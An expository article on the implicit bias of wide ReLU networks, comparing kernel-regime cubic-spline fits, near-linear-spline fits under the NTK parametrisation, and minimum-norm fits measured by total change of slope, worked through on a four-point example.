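# Implicit bias in wide ReLU networks and when their predictions become simple piecewise-linear functions

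## ReLU networks, kinks and the choice among fitting functions

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters that computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The most common activation today is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025). ReLU maps a number z to max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of network, each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, and no connections run backwards. The layers before the output layer are hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width.

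Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match a set of examples. A wide ReLU network usually has far more parameters than examples, so it can match them exactly in infinitely many ways. The resulting functions agree on the examples but differ elsewhere, where predictions matter. Several well-known papers suggest that training tends to end at a simple piecewise-linear function, one with few straight pieces. How far this is true depends on how the network is initialized and scaled, and on what "simple" means.

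### What one hidden layer computes

Consider a network with a single number x as input and one hidden layer of n neurons. Its formula is

f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢx + bᵢ)₊

where (z)₊ is short for max(0, z). Neuron i has an input weight wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, and c is an overall constant. Most authors call this a two-layer network, because they count the output as a layer.

Each neuron contributes zero where wᵢx + bᵢ is negative and a straight line of slope aᵢwᵢ where it is positive. The graph therefore has a kink, a point where its slope changes, at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. Moving from left to right, the slope changes by aᵢwᵢ if wᵢ is positive, because the neuron is active to the right of the kink, and by −aᵢwᵢ if wᵢ is negative, because the neuron is active to the left. In both cases, the change equals aᵢ|wᵢ|. For example, a neuron with a = 3, w = −2 and b = 4 has its kink at x = 2, where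 its slope goes from −6 to 0, a change of +6.

The sum of these contributions is a straight line between kinks, so a network with n neurons has at most n kinks and n + 1 straight pieces. It can have fewer, because neurons whose kinks coincide produce only one kink, or none if their changes of slope cancel. A network with a thousand neurons can therefore have a graph with a single kink.

*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) points out that the parameters are also redundant. Multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number and dividing aᵢ by the same number leaves the kink, the change of slope and the whole function unchanged, but it alters how the network responds to training.

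With two inputs, a neuron switches on or off along a line instead of at a point, and the graph has a crease along that line. With more inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane. The creases divide the input space into linear regions, which are the maximal connected sets on which the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). In the plane, n creases make at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2 regions, so three creases make at most seven. Networks with more hidden layers are also piecewise linear, but the boundaries from later layers can bend where they cross earlier ones.

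### Four points and three perfect fits

The linear spline through the training points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) joins neighbouring points with segments of slopes 0, 1 and 2. A network with two neurons computes it exactly as (x − 1)₊ + (x − 2)₊. The spline has kinks at x = 1 and x = 2, and it predicts 0.5 at x = 1.5.

However, a single neuron, 2(x − 1.5)₊, is enough to fit all four points, because the line through the first two and the line through the last two meet at x = 1.5. This function has one kink and predicts 0 at x = 1.5.

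A third candidate is the natural cubic spline, which has the smallest integral of the squared second derivative, ∫ f″(x)² dx, of all functions that pass through every training point. It consists of cubic pieces that join with equal slope and equal second derivative, and its second derivative is zero at the two end points. For these data the joining conditions are 4M₁ + M₂ = 6 and M₁ + 4M₂ = 6, where M₁ and M₂ are the second derivatives at x = 1 and x = 2, so both equal 1.2. At x = 1.5, the curve lies (1.2 + 1.2)/16 = 0.15 below the straight segment, so it predicts 0.35. No finite ReLU network equals this curve, but a wide enough one can follow it as closely as desired with many small kinks.

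The error on the training points is zero for all three, so the data alone give no reason to prefer 0, 0.35 or 0.5.

### Few kinks, or little change of slope

Calling one of these functions the simplest requires a measure of simplicity, and the literature uses several. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes two common ones, a small norm (roughly, small weights) and smoothness. For piecewise-linear functions of one input, two more concrete measures matter most, the number of kinks and the total change of slope, which is the sum of the absolute values of the slope changes. For a smooth function, the total change of slope is ∫ |f″(x)| dx.

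In the example, the one-kink function changes slope once, by 2, and the linear spline changes slope twice, by 1 each time, so both have a total change of 2. No fit can have a smaller total, because the slope must average 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two. Any fit whose slope rises from 0 to 2 without ever falling reaches this minimum, even if it has no kinks. One such function is flat up to x = 1, follows the parabola (x − 1)² up to x = 2 and continues along the line 2x − 3. It predicts 0.25 at x = 1.5. Fits that reach the minimum can predict any value from 0 to 0.5 there.

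The table compares these fits with one more, which dips below zero between the first two points. It equals −x up to x = 0.5, x − 1 from there to x = 2, and 2x − 3 after that.

| Fit | Kinks a ReLU network needs | Total change of slope | ∫ f″² | Prediction at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(x − 1.5)₊ | 1 | 2 | infinite | 0 |
| Linear spline | 2 | 2 | infinite | 0.5 |
| Parabola between two lines | ever more as accuracy rises | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
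| Natural cubic spline | ever more as accuracy rises | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.35 |
| Dipping fit | 2 | 3 | infinite | 0.5 |

The dipping fit is simpler than the parabola between two lines by number of kinks, but worse by total change of slope, 3 against 2. If the functions are ranked by smoothness, measured by ∫ f″², the natural cubic spline comes first, even though its slope starts at −0.2 and ends at 2.2 and so changes by more than the necessary 2. Every function with a real kink comes last, because an abrupt change of slope makes the integral infinite.

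The difference comes from squaring. One neuron that changes the slope by 2 contributes 4 to the sum of squared slope changes, while a hundred neurons that each change it by 0.02 contribute 0.04 in total. Minimizing this sum therefore favors spreading the bend over many neurons. The sum of absolute slope changes is 2 in both cases.

The linear spline of a data set determines the fewest kinks needed to fit it. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, divide the data into runs of consecutive points at which the spline bends the same way. If the spline bends upwards at the middle of three neighbouring points, any fit needs at least one upward kink between the outer two, so a run of m bends needs m/2 kinks, rounded up. The four-point example has one run of two bends, so it needs one kink.

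In *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data*, Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020) combine the two measures. They first minimise the total change of slope and then look for the fewest kinks among the minimisers, because they found that having several minimisers is much more common than having one. Minimising slope change alone therefore allows fits with few kinks but does not single them out.

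### How training breaks the tie

Training needs a measure of error, and for predicting numbers the usual one is the squared loss,

L(θ) = ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)²

where θ stands for all the parameters together and the sum runs over the training points. Gradient descent starts from random initial weights and repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), with step size η. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which θ follows a smooth path with velocity −∇L(θ). Practical training mostly uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from part of the data.

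A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than the data can determine. With 200 hidden neurons, the formula above has 601 parameters, and the four training points supply four equations. Every term of the gradient has one of the errors f(xⱼ) − yⱼ as a factor, so once all the errors are zero, the gradient is zero and the parameters stop moving. All perfect fits have the same loss, so the one that gradient flow settles at depends on the starting point and on how the parameters enter the function.

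Implicit bias is a training procedure's preference for some fitting functions over others when no penalty term imposes that preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls this implicit regularisation and attributes it to the combination of algorithm, initialisation, parameterisation and training path. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reserves "regularisation" for methods that give up some accuracy on the training data for simplicity. Choosing among functions that fit the training data perfectly gives up no such accuracy, so "bias" is the better word.

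The equation u + v = 2 shows the effect without any network. Gradient flow from (0, 0) moves in the direction (1, 1) and stops at the point (1, 1), the solution closest to the origin, although (2, 0) and (5, −3) also satisfy the equation. Starting from (1, 0), it stops at (1.5, 0.5). If we write u as 10p and run gradient flow on p and v from zero, the answer becomes roughly u = 1.98 and v = 0.02. The set of solutions is the same, but gradient flow reaches a different one because it runs in different coordinates. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves the general version of the first case, that gradient flow from the origin finds the least-squares solution of smallest Euclidean norm, and also warns that implicit bias does not guarantee good predictions on new data.

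No comparably general rule is known for ReLU networks. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes the implicit bias of two-layer networks in regression as still largely open. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, call the current understanding incomplete, particularly when the hidden neurons change substantially during training.

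### Whether the kinks move

The scaling and size of the initial weights determine whether the kinks move during training. Under gradient flow, the speed of an output weight aᵢ depends on the size of wᵢ and bᵢ, while their speed depends on the size of aᵢ. If wᵢ and bᵢ start large and aᵢ starts near zero, a small change in aᵢ changes the slope a great deal, and the errors vanish before the kink at −bᵢ/wᵢ has moved noticeably. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) shows that aᵢ² − wᵢ² − bᵢ² stays constant throughout gradient flow, so the initial imbalance persists. If the formula divides the sum over n neurons by √n, each neuron has to move less as n grows, whereas dividing by n allows substantial movement. When the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation at initialisation, training is in the kernel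 regime, also called lazy training. When the neurons and their kinks move substantially, it is in the feature-learning regime. Williams and colleagues find smooth fits in the kernel regime, including cubic splines if the initial biases are uniformly distributed, and fits close to linear splines in the feature-learning regime, where kinks gather at training points. In the four-point example, the prediction is roughly 0.35 in the kernel regime and 0.5 in the feature-learning regime.

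*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* shows this transition experimentally by varying a factor α that enlarges the input weights and biases relative to the output weights. With a uniform initialisation and α = 3, the trained networks differed from the linear spline by 0.030 on average and from the natural cubic spline by 0.117. At α = 100 they were closer to the cubic spline, with average differences of 0.159 from the linear spline and 0.030 from the cubic. But the close match to the linear spline disappeared under a standard Gaussian initialisation, which concentrates the kinks around zero. So even with one input, the fitted function depends on the initial positions of the kinks as well as the size of the weights.

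### Four papers behind one claim

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, which studies predictions far from the training data, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that "some works show MLP predictions converge to 'simple' piecewise linear functions". They cite four papers, which rest on quite different evidence. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, prove a theorem about training from vanishingly small initial weights. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove which functions need the smallest weights but do not analyse whether training finds them. Williams and colleagues combine an analysis of very wide networks with experiments, and half of their result concerns smooth functions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, calculate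 the average number of linear regions for random initial weights and measure the number during training on images of handwritten digits.

The four papers also mean different things by "simple". For Hanin and Rolnick, it means having few linear regions, far fewer than the exponential maximum, though the number still grows with the number of neurons. Savarese and colleagues study a quantity that is essentially the total change of slope. On the four points, this quantity is the same for the one-kink function, the linear spline and the parabola between two lines, so it doesn't determine the prediction at x = 1.5, which can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

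## The neural tangent kernel and the smooth functions it selects

In the kernel regime, the network is almost linear in its weights, so theorists can work out exactly which function gradient flow fits to the data. That function depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how strongly an error at one input changes the prediction at another. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes NTK theory as among the most successful tools for analysing how networks train and how well they predict. For networks with one input, the theory predicts cubic splines under one common scaling of the weights and functions very close to the linear spline under another.

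### From weights to outputs

Write f(x, θ) for the output at input x and θ₀ for the initial parameters. When θ is close to θ₀,

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x, θ₀) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to every parameter, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in the parameters but not in x, because each entry of ∇f(x, θ₀), called a feature, is a fixed nonlinear function of x. Training the linearised network changes only how much each feature contributes.

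Gradient flow on the squared loss moves the parameters with velocity −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ). By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave K its name. If the output at the training point xⱼ is too high by 1, the prediction at x falls at the rate K(x, xⱼ) as a result. Predictions at inputs with similar gradients therefore move together, while an error at one input has no effect on the prediction at another whose gradient is perpendicular.

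The equation holds at any width, but it is hard to solve because the kernel depends on the current parameters, so the kernel is random at the start and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that when the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel is no longer random and stays constant during training.

### Why the kernel stays fixed

A network with one input and one hidden layer shows the reason. Put a factor 1/√n in front of the sum over neurons, so that

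f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢx + bᵢ)₊

and let all the parameters start as independent standard normal numbers. This convention is the NTK parametrisation. The derivative with respect to the output weight aᵢ is (wᵢx + bᵢ)₊/√n. The derivatives with respect to wᵢ and bᵢ are aᵢx/√n and aᵢ/√n where the neuron is active, and zero elsewhere. Multiplying and adding gives

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [(wᵢx + bᵢ)₊ (wᵢx′ + bᵢ)₊ + aᵢ² (xx′ + 1) sᵢ(x) sᵢ(x′)]

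where sᵢ(x) is 1 if neuron i is active at x and 0 otherwise. The kernel at the start is an average of n independent random terms, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value, with fluctuations of order 1/√n.

Training hardly changes this average. Each derivative is of order 1/√n, so each parameter moves a distance of order 1/√n before the errors vanish, or around 0.01 with 10,000 neurons. The output still changes by a finite amount, because n neurons each contribute a movement of order 1/√n times a derivative of order 1/√n. But each term of the kernel changes only by order 1/√n, except for the terms of neurons that switch on or off at x or x′, which jump. A neuron can only switch if its kink starts within about 1/√n of one of these inputs, and only a fraction of about 1/√n of the neurons start that close. The kernel therefore changes by order 1/√n.

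Jacot and colleagues proved the corresponding result for any number of layers. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial parameters. Their proof that the kernel stays constant during training assumes a twice-differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU, though they add that the assumption does not seem strictly necessary. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* that the trained network and its linearisation differ by order n^(−1/2) throughout training if the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the extreme eigenvalues of the kernel on the training data. Their theorem also excludes ReLU, because it assumes that the derivative of the activation has no jumps. For two-layer ReLU networks, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) proved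 in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* that the kernel and the trained function converge to their infinite-width limits uniformly over all training times and all inputs in a bounded region.

Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks of varying width n, each with three hidden layers, on 128 images of handwritten digits for 2¹⁷ steps. As n grew, the relative change in the input and output weights shrank like 1/√n, and the change in the kernel shrank faster, at close to 1/n.

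Width is only one way to reach this regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced it to the scale of the output. Suppose a model has a single parameter, f = α(w² − 1), where w starts at 1 and training must raise f from 0 to 1. If α = 1, w must grow to 1.41, and the derivative of f grows by 41 percent. If α = 100, w only has to grow to 1.005, and the derivative grows by half a percent. Both models have one parameter, but the second is nearly linear over the range that w covers.

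Their general criterion for a model h with the squared loss is that the following number is much smaller than 1:

‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" uses a single number to predict when training is lazy, meaning that the model stays close to its linearization. The number is the distance the output has to cover times the size of the model's second derivative, divided by the square of the size of its first derivative. Training is lazy when this number is small. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the model by α divides the number by α. For a sum over n neurons scaled by s(n), its expected value is at most of order 1/√n + 1/(n·s(n)). With s(n) = 1/√n, both terms go to zero, so a wide enough network becomes lazy. With s(n) = 1/n, the second term does not shrink, and the infinite-width limit is the mean-field limit, in which neurons move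 substantially.

### The fit nearest the starting weights

With a fixed kernel, the training equation is linear. Collect the values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) for all pairs of training points in a matrix. The errors then shrink exponentially along each eigenvector of this matrix, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. If all eigenvalues are positive, every error goes to zero and the trained function is

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Σⱼ cⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

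where f₀ is the function that the network computes before training, and the coefficients cⱼ solve the linear equations f_∞(xⱼ) = yⱼ. Training adds one multiple of the kernel for each training point. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are positive for distinct inputs on a sphere, and Lai and colleagues proved it for two-layer ReLU networks with biases on any bounded set of inputs.

The same solution is also the exact fit whose parameters are closest to their starting values θ₀. Under gradient flow, the velocity is always a combination of the gradients ∇f(xⱼ, θ₀) at the training points, so the total movement θ − θ₀ is too. Any other parameters that make the linearised network fit the data give the same outputs at the training points, so they differ from the final ones by a vector perpendicular to all these gradients. By Pythagoras' theorem, they lie farther from θ₀. The flow for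 u + v = 2 from (1, 0) likewise ended at the nearest solution, (1.5, 0.5).

This closeness also defines a measure of a function's complexity, called its norm. The norm of a function g is the length of the shortest parameter change that adds g to the output of the infinitely wide linearised network. Among all functions f that fit the data, training selects the one for which f − f₀ has the smallest norm. The initial function f₀ remains part of the result, so different random starts lead to different predictions between the training points. Lee and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 networks and found that the spread of their predictions matched the theory. Some researchers remove f₀ by starting with pairs of identical neurons that have opposite output weights, so each pair cancels.

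### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

For ReLU, the average over random neurons has a closed form. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, study a two-layer network without biases, with any number of inputs and a factor √(2/n) in front of the sum. Its limiting kernel is

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ [u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u)]

where u is the cosine of the angle between x and x′, and

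κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π

κ₁(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]/π

The term with κ₁ comes from the output weights, whose features are ReLU functions. The term with κ₀ comes from the input weights, whose features contain the factor sᵢ(x) and so jump where neuron i switches on. The value of κ₀ is twice the probability that a random neuron is active at both inputs.

The jumps make the function space rougher. For two inputs of length 1 that are a small distance ε apart, the difference between their ReLU feature vectors has length at most ε. Most of the step-like features are the same for both inputs, but a fraction of the neurons proportional to ε switch on or off between them, and each of those neurons' step-like features changes by its full height. The squared length of the difference between the step-like feature vectors is therefore proportional to ε, and the length is proportional to √ε.

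Bietti and Mairal bound how much a function of norm 1 in the kernel's function space can differ between inputs x and y. When both layers train, the difference is at most √(min(‖x‖, ‖y‖)·‖x − y‖) + 2‖x − y‖, which is 0.12 for inputs of length 1 that are 0.01 apart. When only the output weights train, the bound for the same inputs is 0.01. They also prove that no bound proportional to the distance exists when both layers train, so the space contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily steep slopes. These results describe the infinite-width limit, and Bietti and Mairal note that a network of finite width need not be as smooth.

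The kernel's eigenvalues determine how the norm of an oscillation grows with its frequency. On the unit sphere in p dimensions, the eigenvalues for patterns of frequency k fall like k^(−p) when both layers train, and at least as fast as k^(−p−2) when only the output weights do, leaving aside frequencies that a network without biases cannot produce. On a circle, where p = 2, the squared norm of a wave of fixed height therefore grows like k² or k⁴, as do ∫ g′(x)² dx and ∫ g″(x)² dx respectively. Among functions through a set of points on a line, the linear spline minimises ∫ g′² and the natural cubic spline minimises ∫ g″². This suggests that training the hidden weights alone favours something close to a linear spline, while training the output weights alone favours something close to a cubic one.

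### Cubic splines from the output weights

The cubic spline appears in a theorem by Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*. They use the standard parametrisation, f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢx + bᵢ)₊, with no factor in front of the sum. The input weights and biases start at a size that does not depend on n, and the output weights at order 1/√n. Full-batch gradient descent with a small enough step size then fits the data, after an adjustment described below. Between the smallest and the largest training input, the trained function lies within order n^(−1/2) of the fitting function g that minimises

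∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx

with high probability over the random start. The function ζ (zeta) depends only on how the input weights and biases start:

ζ(x) = ∫ |w|³ p(w, −wx) dw

where p(w, b) is their joint probability density. Equivalently, ζ(x) is the density of kinks at x times the average of w² over neurons with kinks there.

A short calculation gives this penalty when f₀ = 0 and only the output weights move. Gradient descent then finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared changes Σᵢ (Δaᵢ)². Each Δaᵢ adds Δaᵢ|wᵢ| to the change in slope at the neuron's kink, and over a short interval of length dx around x these contributions must add up to g″(x) dx. The sum of squares is smallest when each Δaᵢ in the interval is proportional to |wᵢ|, and the interval then contributes g″(x)² dx / (n ζ(x)) to it. Adding up the intervals gives the integral above, apart from the constant factor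 1/n. The penalty on curvature is therefore smaller where there are more kinks or the input weights are larger.

If w is uniform on [−A, A] and b is uniform on [−B, B], ζ is constant for |x| ≤ B/A, where it equals A³/(8B). A constant ζ leaves the unweighted integral, so if f₀ = 0, the minimiser is the natural cubic spline. The biases must have a wide enough range for this. The default initialisation of the software library PyTorch uses the same range for both, so for a network with one input, ζ is constant only on [−1, 1]. For independent normal weights and biases with standard deviations σ_w and σ_b,

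ζ(x) = 2σ_w³σ_b³ / [π(σ_b² + σ_w²x²)²]

When both standard deviations equal 1, the penalty on the same squared curvature is 100 times as large at x = 3 as at x = 0. Jin and Montúfar also show that a suitable joint distribution of weights and biases can produce almost any positive curvature penalty 1/ζ, as long as ζ has a finite integral.

The adjustment subtracts a suitable straight line from the data. Adding a line ux + v to a function doesn't change its second derivative, so the integral stays the same, but a network has to change its neurons' output weights to produce the line. Jin and Montúfar therefore prove the theorem for the adjusted data yⱼ − uxⱼ − v, and they suggest the ordinary regression line as a practical choice. In their experiments on five points between −2 and 2, the gap between network and spline shrank like n^(−1/2) without any adjustment. After they added the line 10x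 + 10 to the data, the gap stopped shrinking at about 1,280 neurons and remained small but nonzero.

For the four points of the running example, a uniform initialization with B ≥ 3A gives the natural cubic spline after we add the line back. This spline predicts 0.35 at x = 1.5. Its second derivative is 1.2 between x = 1 and x = 2, so if a network has 100 kinks there, each needs to change the slope by only about 0.012.

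With a standard normal initialisation, the fit is still smooth but is no longer the natural cubic spline. The minimiser's second derivative is now ζ(x) times a function that is linear between training points and zero at the outer two. Solving for the two unknown values gives a second derivative of 0.59 at x = 1, 1.57 at x = 1.5 and 1.23 at x = 2. Much of the bend around x = 2 shifts to the left, where kinks are denser, and the prediction at x = 1.5 falls to 0.32.

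Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, had already proved that when the first layer keeps its random initial values, training the output layer leads to smooth spline interpolation as the number of neurons grows. They also showed that stopping early corresponds to a smoothing spline, which accepts some error on the data in exchange for less curvature. Jin and Montúfar find the same trade-off when all the parameters are trained, with a curvature penalty whose weight after t steps is proportional to 1/t.

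For functions of several inputs, Jin and Montúfar's penalty measures curvature across hyperplanes using the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every hyperplane. If the input weight vectors start uniformly distributed on the unit sphere and the biases uniformly distributed on a wide enough interval, the trained function is f₀ plus a polyharmonic spline. This spline is an affine function plus a weighted sum of the cubed distances ‖x − xⱼ‖³ to the training points xⱼ.

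### Almost straight segments from the same regime

Lai and colleagues also study very wide two-layer ReLU networks with one input, squared loss and gradient flow, but they reach a different function. They use the NTK parametrisation with standard normal weights and biases, and paired neurons so that f₀ = 0. Their N training inputs are equally spaced on [0, 1], and the labels are values of a continuous function plus normal noise. If training runs for longer than a constant times N² log N, the trained network differs from the linear spline by at most a constant times

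√(log N)/(N − 1)²

everywhere on [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − C/N for some constant C. In their numerical check with random labels and up to 1,000 data points, the largest gap shrank like 1/N².

When the data come from a smooth function, any reasonable curve through the points comes close to the linear spline once the points are dense. With noisy labels this can fail, because the labels keep jumping by similar amounts however close the inputs are. Suppose the labels alternate between 0 and 1. Away from the ends of the data, the cubic spline rises from each 0 to the next 1 along the curve 3t² − 2t³, where t runs from 0 to 1. This curve differs from the straight segment by up to 0.096. Packing the points more densely squeezes the curve horizontally but does not reduce that gap, so a cubic spline does not satisfy the bound that Lai and colleagues prove.

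The difference shows even with four points. For one input, their kernel is

K(x, x′) = (2/π)(π − ψ)(xx′ + 1) + |x − x′|/π + 1

where ψ is the angle between the vectors (x, 1) and (x′, 1). Solving the four linear equations for the running example with this kernel gives a prediction of about 0.47 at x = 1.5, much nearer to the linear spline's 0.5 than to the cubic spline's 0.35.

Connecting noisy labels with straight segments gives poor predictions. Lai and colleagues prove that the fully trained network's error stays above a positive constant, no matter how many equally spaced points it has. Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, obtained a similar result for noisy data on spheres of any fixed dimension, where the expected squared error falls more slowly than any power of N. Stopping earlier helps, and according to Lai and colleagues, a training time proportional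 to N^(2/3) gives the best possible rate for functions in the kernel's space. With N = 1,000, N^(2/3) is 100 while N² log N is about 7 million, so a network stopped at a good time is still far from a linear spline.

### How the parametrisation decides between them

Comparing the gradients of the two layers shows that the two theorems agree. In the standard parametrisation, the derivative with respect to an output weight is (wᵢx + bᵢ)₊, which does not shrink with n. The derivatives with respect to wᵢ and bᵢ contain the output weight aᵢ as a factor, which starts at order 1/√n. Summing the squares over n neurons gives order n for the output weights and order 1 for the input weights and biases. Training a wide network therefore changes its function almost entirely through the output weights. Jin and Montúfar prove that training them alone gives the same linearised function as training all the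 parameters, up to order 1/n.

In the NTK parametrisation, the factor 1/√n is outside the trainable weights, and the output weights start at order 1. All the derivatives are then of order 1/√n, and both layers contribute to the kernel in the limit. The network can have the same distribution of initial functions as before, but gradient descent with a single learning rate leads to a different trained function.

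The two layers contribute parts of different smoothness to the kernel. As a function of x, the part from the output weights is smooth at x = xⱼ except for a term proportional to |x − xⱼ|³, whose third derivative jumps there. The part from the input weights and biases contains a term proportional to |x − xⱼ|, which has a kink at xⱼ. The trained function is f₀ plus a sum of kernels centred on the training points, so its pieces join at those points like the pieces of a cubic spline if only the output weights contribute, but it has kinks there if the input weights also contribute.

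The kinks at the data can form without neurons gathering there. If a neuron is active to the right of its kink and the kink shifts slightly to the left, the output rises by a small constant everywhere to the right, apart from a very short ramp. Many such shifts, each of order 1/√n, can add up to any slope. The penalty for building a function g from small steps is roughly ∫ g′(x)² dx, which stays finite at a kink, unlike the penalty for building it from small slope changes, ∫ g″(x)² dx.

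Lee and colleagues give an exact conversion between the two conventions. For a two-layer network, the standard parametrisation with one learning rate is equivalent to the NTK parametrisation with the learning rate for the input weights and biases reduced by a factor of order n. Their linearisation result holds for both conventions, so both belong to the kernel regime, but they have different kernels. The kernel regime therefore gives cubic splines only if the output weights dominate and the kinks start out evenly spread. The table shows the resulting predictions for the four points.

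| Parametrisation | Initial weights and biases | Infinite-width fit with f₀ = 0 | Prediction at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Uniform, with B ≥ 3A | Natural cubic spline | 0.35 |
| Standard | Standard normal | Cubic-type spline with weighted curvature | 0.32 |
| NTK | Standard normal | Close to the linear spline, with kinks at the data | 0.47 |

The two rows for the standard parametrisation include the adjustment for straight lines.

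### Where the kernel description stops

All these results require that neurons barely move, so they do not cover the feature-learning regime. They also require a width that is "sufficiently large" for the given data set, which can be very large. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearisation shrinks with width but grows with the number of training examples. For one-dimensional inputs, Lai and colleagues showed that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is proportional to the smallest distance between two training inputs. Closely spaced points therefore take much longer to fit, which gives the network more time to depart from its linearisation.

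Lee and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the network follows its linearisation only for learning rates below their threshold, and their experiments use small learning rates. With the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classification, some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target. Lee and colleagues observed that the linearised network can then become a poor approximation late in training, especially if the network is narrow.

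Researchers disagree about whether networks used in practice are in the kernel regime. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a type of image classifier, with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 data set. It behaved much like its linearisation, and they suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in the kernel regime. Chizat and colleagues came to the opposite view, finding that convolutional networks of the kind common in computer vision perform worse when a change of scale makes them lazy, to the point where they do no better than some classical linear methods. In a smaller test, they trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100-dimensional data generated by a network with three neurons. The error on new data rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the linearised model's error.

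The two sets of experiments are compatible. Lee and colleagues show that a real architecture can follow the kernel description if it is wide enough and the learning rate is small enough. Chizat and colleagues show that ordinary networks benefit from leaving that regime. A spline theorem for the kernel regime is therefore weak evidence about the functions those networks learn.

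## The function with the smallest weights

Theorists derive the kernel results by following gradient flow from its starting point to the trained function. Others ask which of the functions that fit the data needs the smallest weights, without tracking the path. This question matters in practice because training often includes weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, for some small λ. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) considers networks of a fixed width and lets λ go to zero. The parameters that minimise the penalised loss then stay bounded, and they can only approach parameters with the smallest norm among all those that minimise the unpenalised loss. If the network is wide enough to fit the data exactly, these are the exact fits with the smallest weights.

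### From squared weights to slope changes

For a network with one input and one hidden layer, Savarese and colleagues measure the size of the weights by

C = ½ Σᵢ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²)

and leave the biases free. Rescaling a neuron, with wᵢ and bᵢ larger and aᵢ smaller in proportion, changes this size but not the function. Since (|aᵢ| − |wᵢ|)² is never negative,

½(aᵢ² + wᵢ²) ≥ |aᵢ||wᵢ|

with equality when |aᵢ| = |wᵢ|. Rescaling can always produce this balance and leaves the product on the right unchanged, so |aᵢ||wᵢ| is the smallest size the neuron can have. This product is also the absolute change of slope at the neuron's kink. For example, the neuron 2(x − 1.5)₊ has size 2.5 if a = 2 and w = 1, but only 2 if both equal √2.

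A penalty on squared weights therefore acts as a penalty on absolute slope changes, so spreading a bend over many neurons does not reduce the penalty. In the kernel regime that leads to cubic splines, the input weights are practically fixed and only the squared changes of the output weights count, so spreading a bend over many neurons reduces their sum.

### The cost of a function

The representation cost R(f) is the smallest C with which a network of any width can represent the function f, or approximate it as closely as desired. Savarese and colleagues prove that for one input

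R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right. For a piecewise-linear function, the integral stands for the total change of slope.

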